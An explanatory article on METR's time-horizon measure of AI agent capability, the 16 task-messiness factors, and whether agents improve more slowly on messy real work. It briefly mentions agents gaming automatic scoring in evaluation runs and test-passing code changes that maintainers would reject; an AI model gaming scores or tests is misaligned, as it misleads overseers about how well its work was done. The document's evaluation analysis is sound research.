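# Task messiness and the performance of AI agents on realistic work

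## Clean benchmark tasks, messy work and the time horizon

Task messiness means the features of ordinary work that tests of artificial intelligence (AI) tend to leave out, such as unwritten goals, conditions that change partway through a job, and results that no program can check. AI systems now finish long technical tasks in these tests. How far that success carries over to paid work is still disputed, and messiness is one of the main reasons to doubt that it carries over fully.

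*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a test task that involves writing a script to convert data files from one format to another. The task includes example files from which a careful reader can work out the conversion rules, and a program scores the result. The job takes a skilled person 56 minutes.

Now imagine the same job inside a company. The sales team writes that orders from a new supplier look wrong and asks if someone could fix the import before Friday. The only examples are in a shared folder, and two contradict each other. The company writes its dates in an unusual format that all its programmers know but nobody has documented. One colleague remembers why the old script skipped certain orders, but whoever takes on the job will find out only by asking. On Wednesday the supplier changes its format. Even when the script runs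 without errors, nobody can be sure it is right until the accounts balance at the end of the month.

The test version is a clean task, meaning that it is self-contained, has a clear goal, and produces a result that a program can check. The company's version is messy, although the finished script might be nearly the same.

### How METR measures an agent

Kwa and West did this work at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do. An AI agent is a language model, such as GPT or Claude, that uses tools to work towards a goal over many steps. The model proposes a step, for example running a command or editing a file. Software called a scaffold carries out the step and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one.

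METR wanted a measure of progress that ordinary benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) do not provide. Models quickly reach the top of each benchmark, after which its scores no longer separate them, and there is no good way to compare percentages across benchmarks. Kwa and colleagues therefore measured a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it.

The researchers hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. The 2025 paper draws on more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. This is an average on a logarithmic scale, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. The researchers used their own estimates for 21 tasks that had no timings.

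Agents then attempt the same tasks. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes six independent runs per task, each with a limit on time and on how much text the model may process. METR scores each run as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, METR sets the pass mark at a human level of performance. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring.

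Agents fail more often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, to the decline:

p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, while h and β describe the agent and are fitted to its successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which its fitted chance of success is 50%. The value of β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

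Suppose the fit gives an agent h = 4 hours and β = 0.6, with logarithms to base 2, so that each doubling of task length counts as one step. A one-hour task is two steps below the horizon, so the agent's chance of success is σ(0.6 × 2) = σ(1.2), or about 77%. A sixteen-hour task is two steps above it, and the chance is about 23%. The 80% time horizon is the length at which p = 0.8. This requires the expression inside σ to equal 1.39, which puts the 80% horizon 2.3 steps below four hours, at about 48 minutes. It is about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, within the range of four to six times that Kwa and colleagues found.

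The four hours in a four-hour horizon refer to how long the task takes people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among four-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because task length refers to work that can't simply be divided up.

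METR measures progress by plotting the horizons of successive models against their release dates. For models from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimate that the best agents' horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months. The 95% confidence interval for this doubling time is 166 to 240 days. Over that period, the 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

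### The tasks and why METR built them clean

The 2025 measurements used 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97, largely software work, that take people between one minute and 30 hours. In a nine-minute task, the agent fixes a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour task, it tries to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster. RE-Bench, which is narrower and harder, supplied seven research engineering problems in machine learning, all eight hours long. The remaining 66 tasks, called Software Atomic Actions, are single steps that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script from their names. METR added them so that the scale would include models from before 2023.

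Fairness was one reason to keep the tasks clean. If a contractor and an agent are both new to a project, they should face the same problem, so the task has to include everything that either of them needs. Automatic grading is also practical because one evaluation takes about a thousand runs, which expert graders would need a very long time to read.

This choice probably makes the agents look more capable than they would on real work. AI companies train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever scored well. Any task that a program can grade can also be used for this training. In notes for METR nine months after the paper, one of its main authors concluded that a gradable benchmark will overstate real-world performance unless its makers build more realistic tasks than the AI companies use in training, which is hard.

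### METR's own caveats

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people with little or no background on the project, whom it compares to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knows the project is much faster. Kwa and colleagues checked this on a small set of changes to METR's own code, where contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same issues. The agents succeeded about as often as would be expected from the contractors' times, and less often than would be expected from the maintainers' times. A fix that takes a maintainer one hour can therefore count as a task of 5 to 18 hours on METR's scale.

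METR also warns that most jobs do not consist of well-specified tasks. They involve other people, and an algorithm often cannot score the results. METR calls its own tasks "much 'cleaner' than real economically valuable labor". At the time of the notes written for METR, the suite had no task in which the agent exchanges several messages with a human, so it had no counterpart to the colleague who remembers the skipped orders.

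Time horizons also vary by kind of work. The same notes report horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceive images poorly. A 50% horizon also doesn't show which tasks a manager can safely hand over, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

### The latest figures

METR published its most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to a report in The Information, relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the time horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with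 a little more than threefold at the seven-month doubling time in the original paper.

The length of the horizon is much less certain than its growth, because long tasks are scarce and timing people on them is expensive. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the others. A month later it put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and does not take the specific number literally. By May, METR had added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite at the time. The November update added longer tasks, which should help, but "about a work week" is still a rough estimate.

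Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons themselves because many errors affect all the models alike. If METR has overestimated how long its tasks take, every horizon is too long, but the slope of the trend hardly changes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but there was no data to test this.

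Each doubling of the time horizon may also not be an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, including at the task lengths that matter now, a straight line is a fair approximation.

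### Level gap and trend gap

None of these figures describes messy work directly. In the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues reviewed 63 failed runs by two older models and noticed that agents still struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to seek out information. The November update offers similar evidence. METR had models design new AI evaluations, which requires judgment, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

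Observations like these concern the level gap, which is how much worse agents do on messy tasks than on clean ones at a given time. If today's agents complete 80% of data-conversion jobs in the test version and 40% in the company version, the level gap is 40 percentage points. One round of testing is enough to measure it.

The trend gap is the difference between how fast agents improve on messy tasks and how fast they improve on clean ones. Finding one requires measurements over several generations of models. If there is a large level gap but no trend gap, performance on messy work follows performance on clean work after a delay, and forecasts from METR's chart come true late. If agents improve more slowly on messy work, the chart becomes a worse guide to that work every year, even if the level gap was small at the start.

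People who argue about the chart often conflate the level gap with the trend gap, although the evidence for each is of a different kind. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 messiness factors, which are properties common in real work and thought to be hard for agents. They found a level gap but no trend gap, as agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work shows both gaps. Naam calculates that METR-style horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's, and that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the chart would imply. The METR-style horizons in that comparison are estimated from an index of benchmark scores, and five months at one company is a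 short period for judging a trend. METR's finding is weak in a different way, because even the messiest tasks in its suite had to be clean enough for a program to grade.

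## The 16 messiness factors and how tasks were rated

Besides automatic grading, METR acknowledges four general differences between its tasks and real work. No task involves working with or against other autonomous agents. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource. A single mistake rarely ruins the result, partly because METR has to pay the people it times and would waste money on attempts that one mistake ruined. The environment stays the same unless the agent changes it.

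To find out how much such differences matter, Kwa and colleagues turned them into yes-or-no properties of tasks and added others, for a total of 16 messiness factors.

### How METR chose the factors

METR chose properties that it expected to be both representative of how real tasks are harder than its own and relevant to how well agents perform. Counting the letters in a word would fail the first criterion because it hardly matters in any job, even though language models have gotten it wrong. Boredom would fail the second, since a long, dull checklist tires people but not software.

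METR based both criteria on its expectations, not on a count of how often each property occurs in real jobs. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a 2025 essay, disputes that METR's chart can predict when AI will become transformative. In the comments, one critic asked why anyone should consider the factors representative when real problems often require new thoughts.

Under the relevance criterion, METR looked for properties that seemed to hurt agents, so it acknowledges that the list is "at least somewhat adversarially selected against current models". Agents' results may therefore fall more steeply with the messiness score than they would with a list drawn up without agents in mind. Kwa and colleagues also expect the score to be less useful for models released long before or after their analysis, which they wrote in early 2025. This caveat applies to every model now in use.

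### What the factors mean

Three factors concern what counts as success:

- *Non-explicit scoring description*: the agent doesn't know everything its score depends on, and this leaves it unsure what to do. An example is a request to make a program both faster and smaller, with no hint of which matters more. A question about how many days March 2022 had would not count, even with no scoring rules, because the right course of action is obvious.
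- *Implicit generalizability required*: an answer could meet the stated conditions and still be useless for its evident purpose, and the scoring includes a check for this. METR gives the example of a small language model that is accurate enough but takes a minute to produce each token (a word or part of a word).
- *Not purely automatic scoring*: a person has to judge at least part of the result, as when an editor decides whether a summary is fair.

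Two concern feedback during the work:

- *No provided verification mechanisms*: the task includes no way to check an answer along the way, so checking takes real effort. One RE-Bench problem seems to fit. The agent must predict the best balance between model size and training steps for a large training run, but may only do runs less than a fiftieth as big.
- *Difficult counterfactuals*: the agent can't easily tell whether its own actions caused an effect. METR describes a computer network that sometimes slows down or fails, which the instructions don't mention. If it fails just after the agent has changed something, the cause could be the change, heavy traffic or chance.

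Three describe an environment that changes or that the agent shares with others:

- *Dynamic environment*: things that matter to success change even if the agent does nothing, such as the seats left on a flight it has to book.
- *Real-time coordination*: the agent has to keep in step with other agents or services, or manage several live processes at once. Watching over one training run doesn't count, but a task that requires several at once does.
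- *Suboptimal behaviour exploited*: an opponent takes advantage of the agent's weaknesses. METR's 2025 results included five tasks in which the agent writes code that has to withstand an adversary.

Another three concern limited resources and costly mistakes:

- *Resource limited*: success depends on careful use of something the agent can't replenish, such as a fixed number of guesses. The usual limits on time and computing cost don't count.
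- *Not easily resettable*: the agent can't readily get back to the starting point, even if it has done nothing obviously foolish. Emails that have already gone out to customers are an example.
- *Irreversible mistake availability*: an early mistake could permanently lower the best achievable score, as when a chess player loses the queen in the opening. The rater imagines a fairly weak professional, at the 20th percentile of people with the right background. The factor is present if this person would have more than a 20% chance of making such a mistake in the first half of the work.

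The remaining five cover missing information, novelty, changes to the agent itself and the origin of the task:

- *Information seeking required*: the agent has to find out something it could not be expected to know, for instance by probing an unfamiliar system.
- *Novel situation*: an unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty. In another RE-Bench problem, the agent builds a text-predicting model without division or exponentiation, which standard designs use. This factor is narrower than the need for new thoughts that METR's critic had in mind, since an agent may get around an odd constraint with known methods.
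- *Self-modification required*: the agent has to change part of itself or the code through which it acts, or make itself a new tool. It might have to write a program to open a type of file that its existing tools can't read.
- *Self-improvement required*: the agent has to make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks, for example by producing training data that raises its general ability. Data that helps with only one narrow task counts as self-modification.
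- *Real-life source*: the task comes from a real problem or represents a complete real job, and nobody has deliberately cut it down to something easier. A bug report from a company's own software would qualify.

### Labels, raters and the sum

Two of METR's contractors and one researcher labelled the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. They did not label the single-step tasks that take people a few seconds. For each task, they marked every factor as present or absent. The messiness score M is the number of factors present:

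M = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₆, where each x is 1 if the factor is present and 0 if it is absent

Kwa and colleagues do not report how often the messiness raters agreed. In the same paper, they do report agreement between people who scored proposed changes to METR's own code. Scores from different maintainers of the code had correlations of 88% to 91%, but scores from contractors only 50% to 60%. These figures don't carry over directly, because labelling a task is a different job from reviewing code. But they show that agreement can depend heavily on who does the rating, which makes the missing figure for messiness more important.

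Raters could also easily disagree about how to apply some definitions. To judge irreversible mistakes, they have to estimate how an imaginary person would do on a task the raters may never have tried. The definition of "not purely automatic scoring" has three detailed conditions, but two of them seem to describe tasks that a program does score automatically, so a rater who followed them literally could give the wrong label.

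### A worked example

The 56-minute data-conversion task and its messy counterpart, the supplier import at a company, show how the scheme works. Kwa and colleagues do not list scores for individual tasks, so the labels below are illustrative, based on METR's definitions.

| Factor | Conversion task in the test | Import job at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Non-explicit scoring description | No: correct output is the whole aim | Yes: two examples contradict each other, and nobody has said which is right |
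| Implicit generalizability required | No: a script that converts the data correctly has served its purpose | Yes: a script that handles only this week's orders is no use, and the sales team will notice |
| Not purely automatic scoring | No: a program scores it | Yes: the sales team and the accountants judge it |
| No provided verification mechanisms | No: the agent can compare its output with the examples | Yes: nobody can be sure until the accounts balance |
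| Difficult counterfactuals | No: the output changes only when the script does | Yes: after Wednesday, a new error could come from the script or the supplier |
| Dynamic environment | No: the files stay the same | Yes: the supplier changes its format |
| Real-time coordination | No | No: questions to colleagues can wait for an answer |
| Suboptimal behaviour exploited | No | No: nobody is trying to profit from errors |
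| Resource limited | No | No: the Friday deadline is an ordinary time limit |
| Not easily resettable | No: the agent can start again from the original files | No, if the company has a test copy of its order system |
| Irreversible mistake availability | No: the agent can rewrite the script | No, if the company has a test copy |
| Information seeking required | Yes: the rules have to be worked out from the example files | Yes: one colleague knows why the old script skipped some orders |
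| Novel situation | No: working out a format from samples is routine | No: the unusual dates are a small part of the difficulty |
| Self-modification required | No | No |
| Self-improvement required | No | No |
| Real-life source | Yes: converting data is a complete, ordinary job | Yes |
| **Messiness score** | **2** | **8** |

Another rater could reasonably reach different totals. The conversion task drops to 1 if the rater thinks METR simplified it from a larger job, and rises to 3 if the rater doesn't count comparing the output with the examples as a check that the task provides. The import job rises to 10 if the company has no test copy and the script writes straight into its live order system, because a bad import could then be hard to undo. It reaches 11 if the rater also treats the unusual dates as a novel situation. The gap between the two jobs is clear on any of these readings, but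 a difference of one or two points between tasks might only reflect who rated them.

Information seeking is also rated yes or no, so the test and the company's version of the job each get one point, even though the company's version requires much more of it. In the test, the agent has to read files that METR has provided. At the company, it has to discover that the old script skipped certain orders for a reason, find the one person who knows the reason, and ask.

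### How the scores were spread

The HCAST and RE-Bench tasks had a mean messiness score of 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details. The import job is a few days of ordinary office work, yet it scores 8, and no task in METR's set scored higher.

The upper half of the scale is therefore empty, and METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks comes only from tasks with scores of 8 or less. Applying it to a research paper assumes the pattern continues above 8, where there is no data. Messier tasks tended to take people longer, and very few short tasks had high scores.

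Some factors could hardly vary across tasks. Because every task was graded automatically, "not purely automatic scoring" should be absent from almost all of them. Real-time coordination with other agents was also ruled out, so a task could get the coordination point only if it involved services or parallel processes. If a factor is almost always absent, METR's data can't show how much it matters, even if it is very common in offices.

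In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin treats the messier half of METR's tasks as more realistic and argues that there is a strong case for making agents' performance on that half METR's headline result. The messier half is probably closer to real work, but it is still very different from it, since even its messiest task scores only 8.

A high score doesn't guarantee realism either. A guessing game with a fixed number of attempts, an unusual rule and an opponent who punishes errors could easily score 5 or 6, even though it resembles hardly any job.

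METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) still lists messiness among the ways tasks in the enlarged suite differ. It treats the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty in the time horizons, ahead of any choice of statistical method.

### Is the score a good measure?

A plain sum treats every factor as equally important. A task gets one point if the agent must write a small tool for itself, and one point if the agent has no way to check its answer. A coding agent would probably find the tool easy to write, but being unable to check its answer could make it fail the whole task. Kwa and colleagues give no argument for equal weights. One practical reason for them is that 16 separate weights would be very unreliable if estimated from only about a hundred tasks, many of them variants of one another.

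Because the factors overlap, some difficulties unintentionally get extra weight. Suppose a task allows the agent five queries to a program that checks answers. This limit can add three points, because the queries are a limited resource, the agent can't reset the count, and wasting them early is an irreversible mistake. Similarly, the lack of a test copy in the import job adds two points. "Real-life source" overlaps with much of the list because it is a sign that other difficulties are likely, rather than a difficulty in itself.

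Several factors describe the grading more than the work. If the company's accountants wrote a program to score the import script and published its rules, the job could lose its messiness points for human scoring and unstated scoring rules, even though the files, the supplier and the code stayed the same. "Implicit generalizability required" also depends on the grader, because the factor is present only if the scoring checks whether the result serves its purpose. This makes sense for predicting benchmark results, since an agent can't lose marks for something nobody checks, but less sense for describing work, because a company with careless reviewers would appear to have less messy jobs.

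Some critics, however, object mainly to the grading. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* singles out precise specification and automatic checking as the most glaring difference between METR's tasks and the problems that matter. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, David Rein, who works at METR and is one of the paper's authors, told Filan that a colleague holds a similar view. The colleague would call none of METR's tasks messy, because an algorithm scores them and the instructions state what to do. On METR's scale, those features account for only a few points out of 16, so a task could score 8 and this colleague would still consider it clean. Rein considers this kind of subjectivity the biggest problem with measures like messiness.

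Rein also mentioned that much of the challenge in real work is figuring out what to do. The list leaves this out because its 16 factors describe a task that somebody has already set. At the company, a good employee might find that the supplier is sending bad data, and that the right response is a phone call rather than a new script. "Non-explicit scoring description" covers part of this difficulty, since it deals with unclear criteria, but it applies only when there is already a task to score.

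The factors also leave out office politics. If the sales team and the accountants want different things from the import, the job may get a point for unclear scoring, but it gets no more if the two departments have been fighting over the matter for years and each expects the programmer to take its side. The scale also doesn't record how long feedback takes, so feedback that arrives after an hour can get the same label as feedback that arrives after a month. Kwa and colleagues mention other gaps in their tasks, including work that demands very high reliability and communication with managers and colleagues. Reliability has no factor of its own, and communication counts only if it has to happen in real time.

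The 16 factors don't measure how much unwritten knowledge of a project a task requires, which may be their most serious omission. One of the changes to METR's own code was to add simple comments to ten files. A maintainer needed less than five minutes and a contractor needed 93 minutes, while three models from 2024 never succeeded in about 30 attempts. The request would probably score low on messiness by METR's definitions, with points for its real-life source, human scoring and perhaps one or two other factors. METR's impression was that the models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of a real codebase. METR designed its benchmark tasks to need very little background, so nearly all of them would have lacked this factor anyway.

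More factors or finer labels might help, but they bring their own problems. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used an AI model to rate METR's tasks on about 25 factors, but says that some definitions were still vague and that yes-or-no labels may have hidden real differences. Rein told Filan that METR was looking for other task properties that explain why models succeed or fail. Rein's best guess was that METR would keep the time horizon, if it could still measure it with confidence, and adjust it with weights or multipliers based on factors like these.

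## Why messiness might slow agents, and for how long

Suppose agents' time horizon on messy work is always their horizon on clean work divided by some number k. If both horizons double every D months, messy work reaches any given horizon later than clean work by

lag = D × log₂(k)

because log₂(k) is the number of doublings between them. With k = 8 and D = 4 months, messy work is three doublings behind, so the lag is 12 months. When agents have an eight-hour horizon on clean tasks, they have a one-hour horizon on messy ones, and a year later they reach eight hours on messy tasks too.

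A constant gap therefore changes forecasts less than its size suggests. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the article that accompanied the original paper, calculated that a tenfold error in its horizons would move arrival dates by only about two years. At the more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the same error would move them by one year.

Slower growth on messy work has a much larger effect. If clean work doubles every 4 months and messy work every 6, then in two years the clean horizon doubles six times and the messy horizon four times, so an eightfold gap becomes 32-fold. In general, the gap after t months is

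k(t) = k(0) × 2^(t/D_clean − t/D_messy)

The lag between clean and messy work also grows. At the start, agents take 18 months to reach the horizon on messy work that they already have on clean work. Two years later, the lag is 30 months.

Kwa and colleagues give a similar comparison for OpenAI's o1, which had a 39-minute horizon. If horizons doubled every 218 days, models would reach a horizon of one working month about 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving o1's horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

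### Why the gap might widen

The main argument for a widening gap starts from how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, so it works best on tasks where attempts are easy to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good answer is, checking one takes seconds, a checker can handle many answers at once, the check closely tracks quality, and it is easy to rank answers from worse to better.

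The supplier import does badly on most of these. The sales team and the accountants may disagree about what a correct import is. The accounts balance only at the end of the month, and they can balance despite two errors that cancel out. There is also only one company to try the script in. Even in software, automated tests can be a poor guide to quality. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would reject many code changes that pass a benchmark's tests.

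Slow or unclear feedback also gives a model less to learn from. A pass-or-fail verdict provides at most one bit of information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that around the time of o1, training on long chains of reasoning yielded less than one bit per 10,000 tokens the model wrote. Unreliable verdicts provide less information. If half of all attempts succeed and the grader is wrong one time in five, each verdict provides about 0.28 bits. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, even a perfect grader provides about 0.08 bits per attempt. Messy tasks often combine long attempts, unreliable graders and rare success.

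Developers can also train on tasks like those in the benchmarks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. Descriptions of the tasks were public, and most of those around that length were cybersecurity contests or machine learning problems, which OpenAI had openly made a priority for its coding models. The essay doesn't accuse any company of training for METR's chart, but argues that the chart measures what companies were already working on, so it is unlikely to generalise. A co-author of the METR paper disagreed with parts of the essay but said that the small number and narrow range of tasks were among the main reasons people misread time horizons.

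In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that agents are strongest on software engineering (SWE) tasks that can be verified easily and with few resources, and that need few new ideas. Greenblatt estimated that the 50% horizon on such tasks in March 2026 was between a month and several years. This was about 20 times the horizon on METR's suite, whereas Greenblatt had expected it to be only about 4 times as long. On randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies, the horizon seemed to be two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and that gap did not seem to be growing rapidly.

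If these estimates are right, METR's tasks are in the middle of the range, and horizons on the cleanest software tasks are 40 to 60 times as long as on ordinary work at AI companies. The estimates are one researcher's judgment, based on personal trials and other people's demonstrations, so they are much less precise than METR's measurements.

The trials also suggest that easy checking isn't enough when a task needs ideas. Greenblatt gave agents two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of work, and the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of it, with low code quality. On an AI research problem that was just as easy to check, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. Researchers had already optimised what the agents were trying to improve, so further gains depended on finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue.

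Greenblatt thinks agents' taste and judgment are improving substantially more slowly than their general abilities. One possible reason is that taste and judgment come mostly from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, where progress may be two to three times slower than in AI overall. If horizons doubled every 8 to 12 months on work that depends on judgment and every 4 months on clean work, an eightfold gap between the two would grow to between 64-fold and 128-fold in two years. However, Greenblatt expected unusually fast pretraining progress in 2026, which could improve judgment quickly.

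The size of the lead on clean tasks also depends on how one measures task length. On the Alignment Forum, a commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argued that agents do well on these projects largely because the projects are easy to divide. In the commenter's view, a huge team of people who knew little about a project could finish it if each person spent a few days choosing and fixing one failing test, so the horizon is closer to a few days or a week. Greenblatt broadly agreed. Some of the 20-fold lead may therefore come from counting large but divisible projects as long tasks, which METR's definition of length rules out.

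Messy work is harder to divide among agents. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra expects teams of agents to handle a surprisingly large class of software projects by splitting them up. But people on a project also benefit from understanding the bigger picture, much of which nobody writes down. Cotra suggests that dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needed this understanding might take two months.

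### Why the gap might stay the same or close

The training argument may explain less of the gap than it seems to. Greenblatt notes that easy checking helps in two ways, because companies can train on the task and agents can test their own work and fix mistakes as they go. On some tasks, the company can grade answers in training but the agent can't easily check its own. Greenblatt's impression is that agents lose much more from being unable to check their own work than from the company also being unable to grade it. Kwa and colleagues noticed a related pattern in METR's suite, where two of the hardest tasks for their length involved guessing a hidden function when agents had reason to limit how often they tested their guesses.

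If agents struggle mainly because they can't tell whether their work is right, they can narrow the gap by building their own checks. Wei points out that preparation, such as writing tests that cover most cases, can make a task easier to verify. In the import job, an agent could run the new script on last year's orders and compare the result with accounts that have already balanced. It would then learn whether the script works within minutes instead of at the end of the month. The comparison would also reveal which orders the old script skipped, but not why it skipped them.

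Some of what models learn on clean tasks should also help on messy ones. In the failed runs that Kwa and colleagues reviewed, an older GPT-4 model kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 cases, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32. Newer models also got better at working out what a person meant. Asked for the tallest building in the world in 1972, GPT-4o in one run looked only at buildings completed that year, whereas o1-preview included older ones. Messy work requires both recovering from errors and understanding vague requests, but these examples come from tasks that a program can grade, so they don't prove that the skills carry over to an office.

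Developers can extend training to less clear-cut work by listing the requirements for a good result and having another model grade each attempt against the list. Such a list can also reveal progress that pass-or-fail grading misses. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, on reproducing an experiment from a published AI safety paper, and graded three attempts per model against 14 requirements. The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but almost every attempt by models before GPT-5 failed as a whole, which made the ability seem to appear suddenly.

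The author also concludes that a task can look impossible to grade only because all the attempts are still hopeless. In 2023 the checklist would hardly have distinguished one model's attempt from another's. This was a single task, though, and a published paper already described the correct result. A checklist helps less with the import job, because much of the difficulty comes from things nobody has thought to write down.

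*9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* argues that "hard to verify" also covers several different problems. One commenter there expects AI to automate tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than the rest. A company could pay accountants to check a thousand imports if the resulting model were valuable enough, but money wouldn't settle a disagreement about what counts as good work. Messy work also becomes a more attractive target as clean work runs out.

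A widening gap could also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, attributes the recent acceleration largely to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning. It predicts a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. If the time horizon on clean tasks doubled every 3.5 months for two years while the horizon on messy tasks doubled every seven, the ratio between them would grow about tenfold, then stop growing once clean tasks returned to seven-month doublings. The November 2026 doubling time of 3.6 months shows no sign of this slowdown yet.

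Some of the gap may depend on the success rate users need. A commenter on the same post notes that users need a higher rate when results are hard to check and failure has serious consequences. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a way to estimate how long agents would take to reach these higher rates. Ord assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work that the task would take a human. Its 90% horizon is then about a seventh of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, Ord calculates, the 99% horizon trails the 50% horizon by a constant delay of about four years. If they double every 3.6 months, the delay would be a little under two years.

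### Is the problem length or messiness?

Longer tasks tend to be messier, so a failure blamed on length may be due to messiness, or the reverse. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, an essay based largely on its author's experience at METR, gives examples. A one-minute coding task may be a single database query with a clearly right answer. An eight-hour task usually requires some taste in design, and a month-long one probably requires talking to the people who want the result. If models lack taste, they will do worse on long tasks even if length itself is no problem.

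The essay also gives explanations other than vague goals. Long tasks may need more specialised knowledge, offer more chances for a random error, differ more from the short tasks models were trained on, or require better management of time and resources.

Ord's model is the simplest version of the random-error explanation. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds 70% of the time on one-hour tasks succeeds 49% of the time on two-hour tasks. Ord judged by eye that this fits METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, without taking messiness into account. But the model is incomplete. As *5 Hypotheses* points out, agents' failure rate falls as a task goes on, and a simple version of the model can't explain why time horizons differ so much between kinds of work. Length also isn't always a good guide to difficulty. METR's *Time horizon limitations*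 (2026) mentions that when OpenAI tested a model on freelance software jobs, its success rate didn't correlate with the price of the job, which should roughly reflect the hours involved.

Researchers can separate the effects of length and messiness only if some tasks are short and messy or long and clean. Suppose agents complete 80% of a suite's short, clean tasks and 40% of its long, messy ones. If the suite has no other tasks, the 40-point difference could be due to length, messiness or both. METR's suite is less extreme, but it has very few short, messy tasks. Adjusting for length can also hide part of the effect of messiness. METR predicts success from length alone, so if long tasks are hard partly because they are messy, the prediction already includes some of that effect, and the excess success rate will understate it.

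The same confusion can make a difference in level look like a difference in trend. Long tasks that a program can score are hard to make, so messiness probably rises faster with task length in real jobs than in benchmarks. Suppose the clean horizon is twice the messy horizon when the messy horizon is 1 hour, and eight times the messy horizon when it is 64 hours. The clean horizon then has to double eight times, from 2 hours to 512, while the messy horizon doubles six times. The doubling time for messy work would be a third longer, even if agents were improving equally fast at every level of messiness.

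### What each view predicts

If general skill drives progress, the ratio between time horizons on clean and messy tasks should stay roughly constant, and the lag in months should have shrunk as progress sped up. An eightfold gap is three doublings, which take 21 months if horizons double every seven months but about 11 months if they double every 3.6 months.

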